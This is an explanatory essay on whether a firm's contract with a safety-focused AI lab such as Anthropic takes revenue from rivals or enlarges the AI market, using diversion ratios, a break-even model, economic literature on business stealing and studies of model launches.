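# Buying from a Safety-Focused AI Lab: Does It Take Revenue from Rivals or Enlarge the Market?

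## The two claims about buying from a careful lab

A company that wants to use an advanced AI model in late 2026 can sign a contract with Anthropic for its model Claude or with OpenAI for ChatGPT, or it can carry on without either. Anthropic and OpenAI are frontier labs, companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. Senior people at both have written publicly that they do not yet know how to make far more capable systems safe. If the company's managers share that worry and judge that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, they may see the Claude contract as a small good deed as well as a business expense, since it pays Anthropic and keeps the money from its rivals. Whether they are right depends on where the money would have gone otherwise.

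If the company would otherwise have signed with OpenAI, the Claude contract moves revenue from one lab to another, which is share shifting, or what economists call business stealing. If the company would otherwise have bought no AI, the contract expands the market, because it adds to total spending on frontier labs and no rival loses a customer. Many purchases are some of each. A firm might sign with Anthropic, cancel a third of its ChatGPT accounts and take the rest of the money from its travel budget. Or it might keep every ChatGPT account and pay for both, which economists call multi-homing.

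Sales records don't show the counterfactual, which is what the buyer would have done without the purchase. To quantify it, an economist estimates a diversion ratio, the fraction of the money a buyer now spends on Claude that would go to ChatGPT if the buyer didn't choose Claude. Surveys more often report an adoption rate, the share of firms or people who pay a provider anything at all. Anthropic's adoption rate can rise while OpenAI's stays the same, and neither rate measures how much buyers spend.

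### How frontier labs earn their money

Individuals mostly pay by subscription. The newsletter essay *Get You a Model* puts the standard plans for Claude, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini at $20 a month each. Software companies mostly pay through an API, which lets their own programs send requests to a lab's model. The lab charges by the token, a unit of text roughly as long as a short word or part of one, so the bill grows with use. Larger organisations negotiate contracts that may combine staff accounts with metered use.

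Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell the strongest models. Meta and xAI in the United States, Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China compete with them.

Training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of computing, which the lab must commit to paying for before any customer pays for the result. The money comes from customers and investors, and investors look at the customers before they decide. Anthropic's finances became easier to see in October 2026, when it filed an S-1, the document a US company submits before it sells shares to the public. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue figure alongside a net loss of $80.7 billion. The loss is misleading because, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it arose when Anthropic's rising share price forced a revaluation of notes it had issued. Cash flow in the first half of the year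 was positive by $3.9 billion. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion on hand. On those figures, investors' money has covered only about $10 billion of Anthropic's spending, and customers have covered most of the rest.

The same filing shows commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of computing, about six times the cash on hand. Only future customers and investors can pay for that. A subscription therefore gives a lab both cash and evidence of demand, and the evidence may be worth more. A commenter in the 2024 forum discussion *What would stop you from paying for an LLM* guessed that a subscriber's main value to OpenAI lay in showing growth and "willingness to pay".

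### The case for paying the careful lab

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have, describes the company as a "calculated bet". The bet is that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. The document also calls commercial success central to Anthropic's mission, because it allows research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms.

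Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives four reasons why a safety-focused company has to train frontier models itself instead of studying only smaller ones. The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models; one example is debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge them. Researchers also need to see how such methods behave as models grow. Finally, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone has to produce convincing evidence of the danger, and Anthropic expects this to require working with large models.

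Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also claims an effect on rivals, which he calls the "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how it works in hiring. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He says customers sometimes have a similar effect. If so, a company that picks Claude for safety reasons would do more good if it also told OpenAI why it lost the sale. The evidence is Amodei's own recollection, and he has an obvious stake in the claim.

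The claim that Anthropic takes revenue from its rivals comes from buyers, not from any of these passages. In 2024, under the forum post *Boycott OpenAI*, one reader described switching to Claude when Anthropic's Opus model began to score about as well as OpenAI's on most benchmarks. The reader accepted the remaining gap in order to deal with a company they thought more ethical. In February 2026 another forum thread, *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*, discussed the argument that successful boycotts pick a single vulnerable target instead of fighting everything at once. One participant complained that the only example was the Montgomery bus boycott, with no evidence that it did much to end segregation, but still thought that lower revenue for OpenAI would be good for the world.

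The full argument runs as follows. Somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not this company buys any. The company has real uses for the tool, and abstaining would mean giving them up without stopping that AI from being built. But it can choose which lab gets its money. A dollar that goes to Anthropic supports safety research at the frontier and strengthens the lab whose habits the buyer would like others to copy. That dollar also does not go to a less careful lab.

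### The case for paying no frontier lab

The reply is that the customer's money would not otherwise have gone to a rival. Many organisations have no settled AI budget until a good product gives them a reason to create one. A lab's reputation for care could bring even more new money into the market, because it reassures buyers who would otherwise have stayed out, such as a nervous hospital or a person who reads about AI risk and would never have paid OpenAI. This new money pays for larger training runs at Anthropic, and it also shows the investors behind OpenAI and Google how much customers are willing to spend. Rivals can gain from that without winning any customers, an effect called a spillover.

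Anthropic accepts part of this. Amodei writes that the Race to the Top works better for the company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic acted on this worry in 2022. After training the first version of Claude that spring, it chose, by its own account, to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it. It started deploying Claude only after the gap between the model and the best public systems had narrowed.

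Mikhail Samin, who runs the AI Governance and Safety Institute, goes much further in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*. He argues that Anthropic's participation in the race brings catastrophe sooner and makes it more likely. As an example, he says that dozens of people work on making Anthropic's models more capable although they would refuse the same job at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If he is right, Anthropic's reputation has expanded the labour market by drawing new talent into the race, as well as moving existing talent between labs.

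Another objection applies even if every dollar spent on Anthropic would otherwise have gone to OpenAI. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3* attributed it to people who campaign for a pause in AI development. They argue that if alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend) is very hard, Anthropic's systems are just as likely to kill everyone as anyone else's. The commenter added that safety-minded leaders might not help, because staying in the race forces them to make nearly the same decisions as everyone else. On this view, buying from Anthropic does shift market share away from its rivals, but the shift has almost no benefit.

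Marcus (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* without expecting extinction. Marcus, a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science, thinks humanity would survive a machine revolt. He fears engineered pathogens, attacks on critical infrastructure, and wars that AI-made disinformation starts or escalates, and he thinks current models are too unreliable for the access people give them. He calls for a boycott of generative AI, with no exception for Anthropic, until the frontier labs "get their house in order".

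Both Marcus and the pause campaigners reject the premise that powerful AI is coming regardless. Marcus answers the objection that China would carry on by saying the United States should make a deal with China, and he quotes the journalist Derek Thompson asking how sure anyone is that China would build such systems anyway. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, with negotiations to follow. If those failed and China seemed set on racing, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that careful developers can build it safely. A buyer who agrees with Amodei has to choose among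 sellers, while one who agrees with Lifland might add a little to the pressure for a pause by refusing to buy, though Lifland's argument is mostly about governments and labs rather than customers.

The two sides disagree partly because one compares the Claude contract with a ChatGPT contract of the same size, which makes it a shift in market share, while the other compares it with no contract, which makes it an expansion of the market. Only the first comparison applies to a company that has already decided to buy something, unless a campaigner persuades it not to buy. The common argument that one customer is too small to matter favours neither side, since a contract too small to speed AI up is also too small to hold OpenAI back.

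### Whether Anthropic is the careful lab

The argument for buying Claude also depends on Anthropic being the right lab to buy from. A large group of prominent people disputed its reputation in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published in November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco nonprofit that led the effort.

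The signatories want such different things that they cannot all have signed to make Anthropic slow down. They include the heads of PauseAI Global and PauseAI US, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and a co-founder of the rival lab xAI. The charges matter more than the names, and *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists those that the Center for AI Safety made. The Center says that Anthropic pitches self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. It also says that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules on the safeguards that more capable models require.

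The first charge has support from outside the campaign. Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning that AI systems take over the work of building better ones, and that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. The filing mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly. But in his November essay, Amodei proposes a legal speed limit to prevent full self-improvement of this kind. Critics can call that hypocrisy, but a company that thinks it cannot stop alone and wants a rule that binds everyone would also be expected to act this way.

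The usual defence of loosening pause commitments is that a developer who pauses alone falls behind and does little to reduce the overall risk. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes this as a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, which gives every lab a reason to loosen its commitments further.

Some of the criticism comes from Anthropic's own staff. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned in September 2026. Fortune (2026) reported his view that the two companies care more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger. In a post that Marcus quotes, Hubinger wrote that the company is "trying its best" but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

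However, Anthropic has made some sacrifices for safety. The most discussed is a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One reader replied that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. The delay went further than Mowshowitz had expected, since a month earlier he had interpreted the S-1 to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry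 did. Lifland called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough, and argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, independent assessors with access much like an employee's. He had proposed in an essay earlier in the autumn that AI companies take in such evaluators, and Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for its rivals. He now wants legislation on frontier AI to include them. In its 2023 *Core views*, the company said it planned to commit to developing models beyond certain capability thresholds only if they met safety standards, and to letting an independent organisation evaluate its models. It has since weakened the first commitment and gone well beyond the second.

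A buyer has to compare labs, and most of this evidence concerns one of them. The MisAnthropic Statement accuses Anthropic's rivals of racing too, and it names no lab as more careful. A reader could accept all of it and still rank Anthropic first, or could decide that no lab qualifies as careful. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) compares companies. It gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, and it ranked OpenAI above every other lab, including Anthropic, on risk assessment, citing OpenAI's broader set of tests and its work with outside testers. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all gradually reversed earlier bans on military use. The rankings also change quickly. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth, so a buyer who chose a lab based on an earlier edition would need to check again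 before renewing.

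## One contract worked through in numbers

Suppose a buyer has decided which lab is the most careful and is about to sign a $1 million contract with it. The values below are illustrations that keep the arithmetic easy, not estimates for a real lab.

### The break-even point

Let d be the fraction of the $1 million that rivals would otherwise have received. It is the sum of the diversion ratios from the careful lab to each of its rivals, measured in money rather than customers. Let r be the harm that a dollar of revenue does at the careful lab, divided by the harm it does at rivals. Harm means whatever the buyer is worried about, such as a higher chance of catastrophe. If r is 0.6, a dollar does 60% as much harm at the careful lab as at a rival.

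The contract gives the careful lab $1 million, which does as much harm as r × $1 million would do at a rival. It also takes d × $1 million away from rivals. With rival revenue as the yardstick, the change in harm is

$1 million × (r − d)

Harm falls only if d is greater than r, so with r at 0.6, rivals must lose more than 60% of the contract's value. If they lose 75%, the contract reduces harm as much as taking $150,000 from them would. If they lose 50%, it increases harm as much as giving them $100,000 would.

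This leaves out the spillover. The rest of the contract, 1 − d, is market expansion. Let g be the extra funding that rivals get for each dollar of market expansion. The change in harm becomes

$1 million × [r − d + g(1 − d)]

Setting this to zero and solving for d gives a new threshold. The contract lowers harm only if

d > (r + g) / (1 + g)

If r is 0.6 and g is 0.2, the share of the contract that must come from rivals is 0.8 divided by 1.2, or about 67%. Anthropic's fundraising and stock market listing offer some evidence about the true size of g. The table gives the required share under other assumptions.

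| | No spillover (g = 0) | g = 0.2 | g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.9 | 90% | 92% | 95% |
| r = 0.6 | 60% | 67% | 80% |
| r = 0.3 | 30% | 42% | 65% |
| r = −0.3 | none | none | 35% |

Unless the spillover (g) is large, it matters less than the buyer's opinion of the careful lab (r). At g = 0.2, moving r from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the threshold by 25 percentage points, while raising g from 0 to 0.2 adds at most 12 points in the rows where r is positive. The campaigners who think every lab's systems are equally dangerous would set r at 1. The threshold is then 100% whatever the spillover, and no contract can lower harm.

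The bottom row is for a buyer who thinks the careful lab's revenue does net good, perhaps because the safety research it pays for outweighs the danger its models add. For this buyer r is below zero, so without a spillover, even a contract made up entirely of new spending lowers harm. A spillover can make the same contract raise harm. If r is −0.1 and g is 0.2, a wholly new contract does $100,000 of good at the careful lab but brings rivals $200,000, so at least 8% of the money must come from rivals for the contract to break even.

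The value of d can also be negative if the two products are complements, meaning that buying one makes the other more useful. A company might build software on Claude, find that some tasks run better on ChatGPT, and pay OpenAI $100,000 more than it would have without the Claude contract. Then d is −0.1, and total spending on frontier labs rises by $1.1 million. With r at 0.6 and g at 0.2, the contract does as much harm as $920,000 of rival revenue. If r is instead −0.3, meaning that the careful lab's own revenue does good, the contract still does as much harm as $20,000 of rival revenue.

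### Three buyers

Take three organisations that each sign the $1 million contract, and keep r at 0.6 and g at 0.2.

A law firm has already decided to spend $1 million on AI, and it buys from the careful lab instead of spending the money on ChatGPT. Here d is 1 and the market doesn't expand, so the contract does as much good as taking $400,000 away from rivals. Buying no AI would do more good, since rivals would lose the whole $1 million and the careful lab would gain nothing, but the firm would have to do without the tool. The $400,000 figure assumes ChatGPT would have cost the same. If OpenAI would have done the work for $700,000, d is only 0.7 and the benefit falls to $40,000.

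A hospital signs a contract with the careful lab because the lab's reputation for safety reassures its managers. It would otherwise have bought nothing, so its d is 0. The contract therefore does as much harm as $800,000 of rival revenue: $600,000 from the lab's own work and $200,000 from the spillover.

A software company already pays OpenAI $2 million a year and adds the careful lab as a second provider. It cuts its OpenAI bill by $100,000 and drops a plan to increase that bill by $150,000. Rivals therefore lose $250,000, d is 0.25, and the contract does $500,000 worth of harm. Rivals would have had to lose about $667,000 for the contract to break even. An outsider who compared the company's bills before and after would see only the $100,000 cut and put d at 0.1, because the accounts don't show the dropped plan. The outsider could also overestimate d by attributing to the contract a cut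 that the company was going to make anyway.

### One buyer's answer and the market average

Together the three contracts cause $900,000 of harm, and their average d is about 42%, well below the 67% threshold. But the law firm is still right about its own contract, because where its money would have gone doesn't depend on what the hospital would have done. Likewise, the hospital can't excuse its purchase by pointing out that most other customers left a rival.

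Conlon and Mortimer (2021), in *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*, make this distinction precise by splitting a market's average diversion ratio into individual customers' ratios and the weight each customer gets in the average. Under their assumptions, a customer's ratio depends only on how that customer ranks the alternatives, so it is the same whether the customer leaves because the price rose, the quality dropped or the product was out of stock. The weights depend on the cause, because a price rise mostly drives away people who care about price, while a product being out of stock affects every buyer.

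Anyone running a campaign therefore needs the average among the people it persuades, weighted by how much they spend. A campaign that asks ChatGPT customers to switch to Claude will mostly recruit buyers like the law firm. A campaign that tells nervous institutions they can finally trust an AI company will mostly recruit buyers like the hospital. With the values used here, this second campaign would do harm even if the typical Claude customer had come from OpenAI.

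An industry-wide policy requires averaging d over more buyers. If a government told all its agencies to buy only from the lab with the best safety rating, the relevant d would be the average over every agency that changed its spending, including those that had bought no AI before. If the careful lab's product disappeared from the market, the relevant d would be the average over all its customers.

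### How economists measure diversion

Economists developed these measurements largely for merger cases. If two sellers merge, and many customers who leave one go to the other, the merged company can raise prices and still keep much of the business. Under the standard definition, if a small price rise drives away 100 customers and 40 of them move to a particular rival, the diversion ratio to that rival is 0.4.

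Surveys are one way to find the number. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority has mostly relied on them in retail mergers, according to Conlon and Mortimer. Too few shoppers would leave over a small price rise to give a reliable sample, so the authority asks where people would go if the shop closed. *Diversion and the Use of Second-Choice Data* (Mortimer, 2022) lists other sources of these second choices, including families' ranked lists of schools and companies' records of sales won and lost. Such sales records would suit AI contracts well, since a sales team often knows which competitor it was bidding against.

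Researchers can also take a product away and watch what people do. Conlon and Mortimer did this with 66 vending machines in downtown Chicago office buildings. As Mortimer describes it, they removed six snacks, including Snickers and Doritos, for about three weeks each. The experiment recorded what people bought instead of what they said they would buy. To filter out ordinary swings in demand, Conlon and Mortimer (2019), in an earlier version of *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*, compared the machines only with periods when total sales were at least as high as during the removal, but not higher by more than the removed snack normally sold.

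When neither method is available, economists estimate a demand model from prices and sales. The simplest common model, the plain logit, assumes that people who leave a product switch to the remaining options in proportion to each option's share. Suppose 20% of potential buyers choose the careful lab, 40% choose rivals and 40% buy nothing. Rivals then have half of the remaining 80%, so the model implies that half of the customers who leave the careful lab go to rivals, and d is 50%. If the economist instead assumes there are twice as many potential buyers, the same sales mean that 10% choose the careful lab, 20% choose rivals and 70% buy nothing. This drops d to 22%, although only the guess about how many organisations might have bought AI has changed. Economists are still working on this problem, judging by the title of *Demand estimation without outside good shares* (2026), where the "outside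 good" is the choice to buy nothing.

The proportional assumption can mislead. In the 2019 version of their paper, Conlon and Mortimer found that for breakfast cereals and cars, the plain logit, which makes this assumption, predicted more switching to the outside good and less to the closest substitute than a model that lets people's tastes differ. If AI buyers behave similarly, the plain logit would overstate how much purchases from the careful lab expand the market.

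Asking about second choices can produce the opposite error. In the car data, the 2021 paper found that second-choice diversion understated switching to no purchase by around 30%, compared with diversion after a small price rise. An error of that size could change the answer for the $1 million contract. If 40% of the money lost after a small price rise would leave the market, d is 60% and the contract falls short of the 67% threshold. A second-choice measure that understated the 40% by the same proportion would give 28% and put d at 72%, above the threshold. The two measures describe different groups of customers, so a campaigner has to decide which group is more like the campaign's customers.

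Diversion between two products also depends on the direction of the switch. In a made-up example from the 2019 version, 10% of people who give up a Honda Civic switch to a Tesla, but nobody who gives up a Tesla switches to a Civic. Similarly, d requires the number of Claude customers who would go to ChatGPT if Claude were unavailable, which can't be inferred from the number of people who left ChatGPT for Claude.

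These standard models all assume that each customer picks a single option, so the shares add up to one. The software company with two providers breaks that assumption, and so do many real AI users. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, offers some of the first evidence on substitution between AI models and finds that many apps use several models at once.

### Where the idea of business stealing comes from

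*Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) shows that when any firm can enter a market after paying a set-up cost, too many firms often do. A new firm earns profit on all its sales, including those it takes from existing firms, but society gains only from output that would not otherwise have existed. If a new firm sells 100 units and existing firms sell 80 fewer as a result, only 20 units are new, but the new firm has still paid the full set-up cost.

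The excess can be large. In Mankiw and Whinston's simplest example, a market that would work best with three firms attracts seven, and one that would work best with eight attracts 26. They also described two forces that work against excess entry. Buyers may value variety, and a newcomer can't charge for the full value of the variety it adds. And if entry makes existing firms sell more, which corresponds to a negative d, too few firms enter. *Free entry versus socially optimal entry* (Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras, 2014) later confirmed this second result in a more general model.

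Mankiw and Whinston treat business taken from rivals as the wasteful part of entry and new output as the useful part. A buyer who worries about AI has to do the opposite, counting business taken from rivals as a benefit and new output as a harm.

Berry and Waldfogel (1999), in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*, made a first attempt to measure the waste. A new radio station can attract people who would otherwise not be listening to the radio, or it can take listeners from other stations. Their model has a single parameter for this. According to Wesleyan University's *ECON 321, Assignment 12*, additional stations increase total listening when the parameter is low and "just steal business from each other" when it is high.

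Berry and Waldfogel estimated that free entry, compared with the best possible number of radio stations, cost stations and advertisers the equivalent of 45% of the industry's revenue. The working-paper version of *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*, which used data from 135 US metropolitan areas, put the loss at 40%. *Optimal Product Variety in Radio Markets*, a later study by Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel, found that a planner who considered only stations and advertisers would close 50% to 60% of the stations in most formats.

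But these figures leave out the value of programming to listeners, who pay nothing. Berry and Waldfogel calculated that free entry would have been optimal if an extra hour of programming were worth about three times as much to listeners as the extra listeners were worth to advertisers. So a good estimate of how much business stations steal is not enough to determine whether there are too many stations. Similarly, two buyers considering an AI contract could agree that d is 50% and still disagree about the purchase, because one sets r at 0.3 and the other at 0.9.

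### Whether one contract is too small to matter

A $1 million contract is about 1/16,000 of the $16.3 billion in revenue that Anthropic reported in its S-1. No executive will order or cancel a data centre because of it, so a buyer might conclude that the contract's effect is zero, whatever the values of d and r.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference*, illustrates the same problem with a butcher who orders chickens in batches. Most purchases change nothing, but a few trigger a new order. If the butcher orders 100 chickens after every hundredth sale, a shopper has a 1 in 100 chance of causing 100 more chickens to suffer, so the expected effect is one chicken. Similarly, if an AI lab commits to another $1 billion of computing each time its revenue grows by $1 billion, a $1 million contract has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering that commitment, so its expected effect is $1 million of computing.

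Budolfson (2018) showed in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences* that this reasoning can fail. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print 25,000 if he ever sold more than 18,000. One more sale could in theory trigger the extra 5,000, but given his sales history it almost certainly won't, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero. Budolfson thinks waste and slack in real supply chains similarly shield producers from the effects of individual purchases.

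Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, accept the T-shirt example but deny that real markets usually work that way. They start from an empirical estimate that a million extra chicken purchases lead farms to raise about 760,000 extra birds. The figure is below a million because higher demand raises the price and some other shoppers cut back. The average purchase therefore adds about 0.76 of a bird, and a shopper needs some reason to think their own purchase has far less effect than the average.

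Unlike chicken shoppers, Richard's customers have such a reason, because they know how far his sales are from the line. Isaacs and colleagues suppose that a shopper can predict the year's national chicken consumption only to within about 20 million birds either way. Even if production moves in large jumps, the shopper can't tell whether the next jump is near or far, and this uncertainty pulls the expected effect back towards the average. They calculate that it is at least 0.68 of a bird. They also answer the point about slack. If nine out of ten signals get lost between the shop and the farm, the expected effect of a million purchases falls by the same proportion as the effect of one, and the evidence shows that a million purchases do have an effect.

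For AI contracts, this reply's point about uncertainty looks strong, since no customer can predict a fast-growing lab's revenue to within a few million dollars. Its premise that large changes in sales change what the producer does is weaker. Isaacs and colleagues have decades of data on chickens, but an AI lab with more than $100 billion in the bank, or one that can't get any more chips, might train the same models whether or not a thousand more customers signed up.

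That would be a serious objection, but it would apply to a campaign of a thousand buyers as much as to one, so it would not depend on the small size of a single purchase. The philosophy post *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) argues more generally that the best reasons for thinking one person's choice has no effect are usually also reasons for thinking the whole group's choices have none.

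The buyer can adjust r to allow for labs that respond little to extra revenue. If extra revenue changes little at any lab, the benefit and the harm shrink together and the threshold doesn't change. If the careful lab has plenty of cash and its rivals don't, an extra dollar matters less at the careful lab than at a rival, and r falls. Halving r from 0.6 to 0.3 lowers the threshold from 67% to 42%.

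Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, describes another way a choice can have no effect. In Bernard Williams's example, George, a chemist, can take a job developing chemical weapons, but if he refuses, another scientist will do the same work. His choice makes no difference even though the job is important, and considering small probabilities doesn't change that. Venkatesh adds that this kind of pre-emption is often only partial, as when someone else burns most, but not all, of the fuel a household saves.

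The same thing can happen to a lab that has sold all its computing capacity. If the hospital turns down the $1 million contract, another customer takes its place and the lab earns the same money. If the hospital signs, it pushes that customer out. If that customer goes to a rival, the rival gains $1 million, which is worse than the $800,000 of harm in the earlier calculation. If the law firm signs, it takes $1 million away from OpenAI, but the customer it pushes out may spend $1 million there, cancelling the benefit.

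## What happened to rivals when new models were launched, 2023–2025

A model launch is roughly the reverse of Conlon and Mortimer's vending-machine experiment, because it adds a product instead of removing one. Economists can then check which existing products lose business to the new one. If a new Claude model takes customers from OpenAI, use of OpenAI's models should fall when it launches, or at least grow more slowly. Three studies published between April 2025 and March 2026 looked for this effect, two in records of API use and one in data on phone apps. Rivals mostly kept growing, but this doesn't establish that the market expanded, because a rival can lose business to a new model and still grow.

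### New Claude models mostly replaced older ones

OpenRouter gives software developers a single connection to hundreds of models from nearly every lab, and it publishes how many tokens each model handles. Fradkin (2025) plotted its daily figures for January to April 2025 around three launches. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dropped at once, and use of the new model stabilized within weeks. Fradkin discussed the results with Benzell in *One LLM to rule them all*, a May 2025 podcast episode, and gave a rough figure of "about 80% cannibalization", which would normally mean that four-fifths of the new model's use came from Anthropic's older one.

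Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) replaced this early study with a larger one, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They chose six launches of models that did well on OpenRouter, compared each new model with the five most popular models at the time, and plotted token use for about 20 days before and after the launch. After Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on 24 February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost almost one token for every token the new model gained, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Developers later moved from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Sonnet in much the same way, although many stayed with the older model.

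The study also used records from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which show how many firms use each model. The share of firms using each of the two most popular existing models had been fairly flat, but it fell steeply as soon as OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. OpenAI made the only widely used models on Azure in that period, so it was mostly replacing its own products.

We can learn little from upgrades like these about d, the fraction of a purchase that rivals would otherwise have received. Suppose that 80 of every 100 tokens on Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other 20 are new to Anthropic, and only those 20 matter for whether Anthropic takes business from rivals. If 10 of them came from rivals, d for the new business is 50%. But OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and everyone else share that loss of 10, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone loses 80, so the rivals' losses can be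 too small to see on a chart that clearly shows Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decline.

MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, a summary of a workshop where Fradkin presented this work, concludes that demand for new models "rarely comes from cross-creator substitution" (switching between labs). That fairly describes total demand for the new model in the Claude launches, but it doesn't follow that the demand that was new to Anthropic rarely came from other labs.

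### Gemini and Grok seemed to enlarge the market

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, launched on 5 February 2025, was fast and cheap but not a frontier model. It soon processed more tokens than any other model on OpenRouter, but no other leading model's usage visibly fell. Total usage of the platform grew as Gemini 2.0 Flash's usage grew. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as market expansion, and they found few if any signs of substitution when Gemini 2.5 Flash followed.

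The most dramatic case Demirer and colleagues describe is Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model that xAI launched in late August 2025. Within a week it won a huge share of usage on OpenRouter, helped by deals with coding apps, one of which (Roo Code) offered it free. Usage of Claude 4 Sonnet, perhaps the leading coding model at the time, stayed on its previous trend, as did usage of the other top models. The researchers conclude that Grok Code Fast 1 enlarged the market.

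The paper also describes xAI as gaining substantial market share from Google and Anthropic at the same time. The two descriptions are compatible, because a lab's share can fall without a rival taking any of its business. If two labs handle 40 tokens each and others handle 20, a newcomer that adds 30 tokens of new demand cuts each big lab's share from 40% to 31% without taking any tokens from either.

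### How growth can hide lost business

A rise in total usage doesn't prove that a launch expanded the market either. Suppose a rival lab handles 100 billion tokens a day and the safety-focused lab handles 50 billion. Without a launch, the rival would grow to 120 billion in a month and the safety-focused lab would stay at 50 billion. If the safety-focused lab launches a model and gains 20 billion, 8 billion of which would otherwise have gone to the rival, then 12 billion are new. Total usage rises from 150 billion to 182 billion, but the launch accounts for only 12 billion of that increase.

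| Billions of tokens a day | Before the launch | A month later, with the launch | A month later, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful lab | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Rival | 100 | 112 | 120 |
| Total | 150 | 182 | 170 |

The rival lost 8 billion because of the launch, so d is 40%, and the market expanded by 12 billion. Working this out requires the last column, and an economist has only the first two. Those show that the rival grew by 12 billion, so it seems to have lost nothing and d seems to be zero. They also show that the whole market grew by 32 billion, more than the new model sold, so the launch seems to have helped everybody.

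Using market shares doesn't fix the comparison. The rival's share falls from 67% to 62%, but it would still have fallen to 63% if all 20 billion had been new and the rival had reached 120 billion out of 190 billion. The rival's share is therefore only one point lower with a d of 40% than with a d of zero.

The economist has to replace the missing column with a forecast. To estimate d, she subtracts the rival's actual use from its forecast use and divides the result by the 20 billion that the launch gained. A forecast of 120 billion gives the right answer, 40%. A forecast of 115 billion gives 15%, and one of 126 billion gives 70%. A forecasting error of about 5% can therefore put d far below the $1 million contract's 67% break-even point or slightly above it. The problem is worse when the launch is smaller compared with the rival, because the same forecasting error is divided by a smaller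 number.

Forecasting use on OpenRouter to within 5% was unrealistic in early 2025 because the platform was growing so fast. Total use rose from about 50 billion to 250 billion tokens a day over the period Fradkin studied, which at a steady pace is growth of about a third every 20 days. A model whose use stayed flat for the 20 days after a rival's launch would have ended up a quarter below the level it needed to keep up with the platform's average growth.

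Use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's V3 flattened as Google's flagship, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained share after its launch in spring 2025. Demirer and colleagues saw no sudden break that would suggest substitution, but Google had released a limited experimental version about ten days earlier, which made the launch date less distinct. The older models may have lost growth to Gemini, or they may have followed the usual pattern, since Fradkin had found that use of new models climbs quickly and then levels off within weeks.

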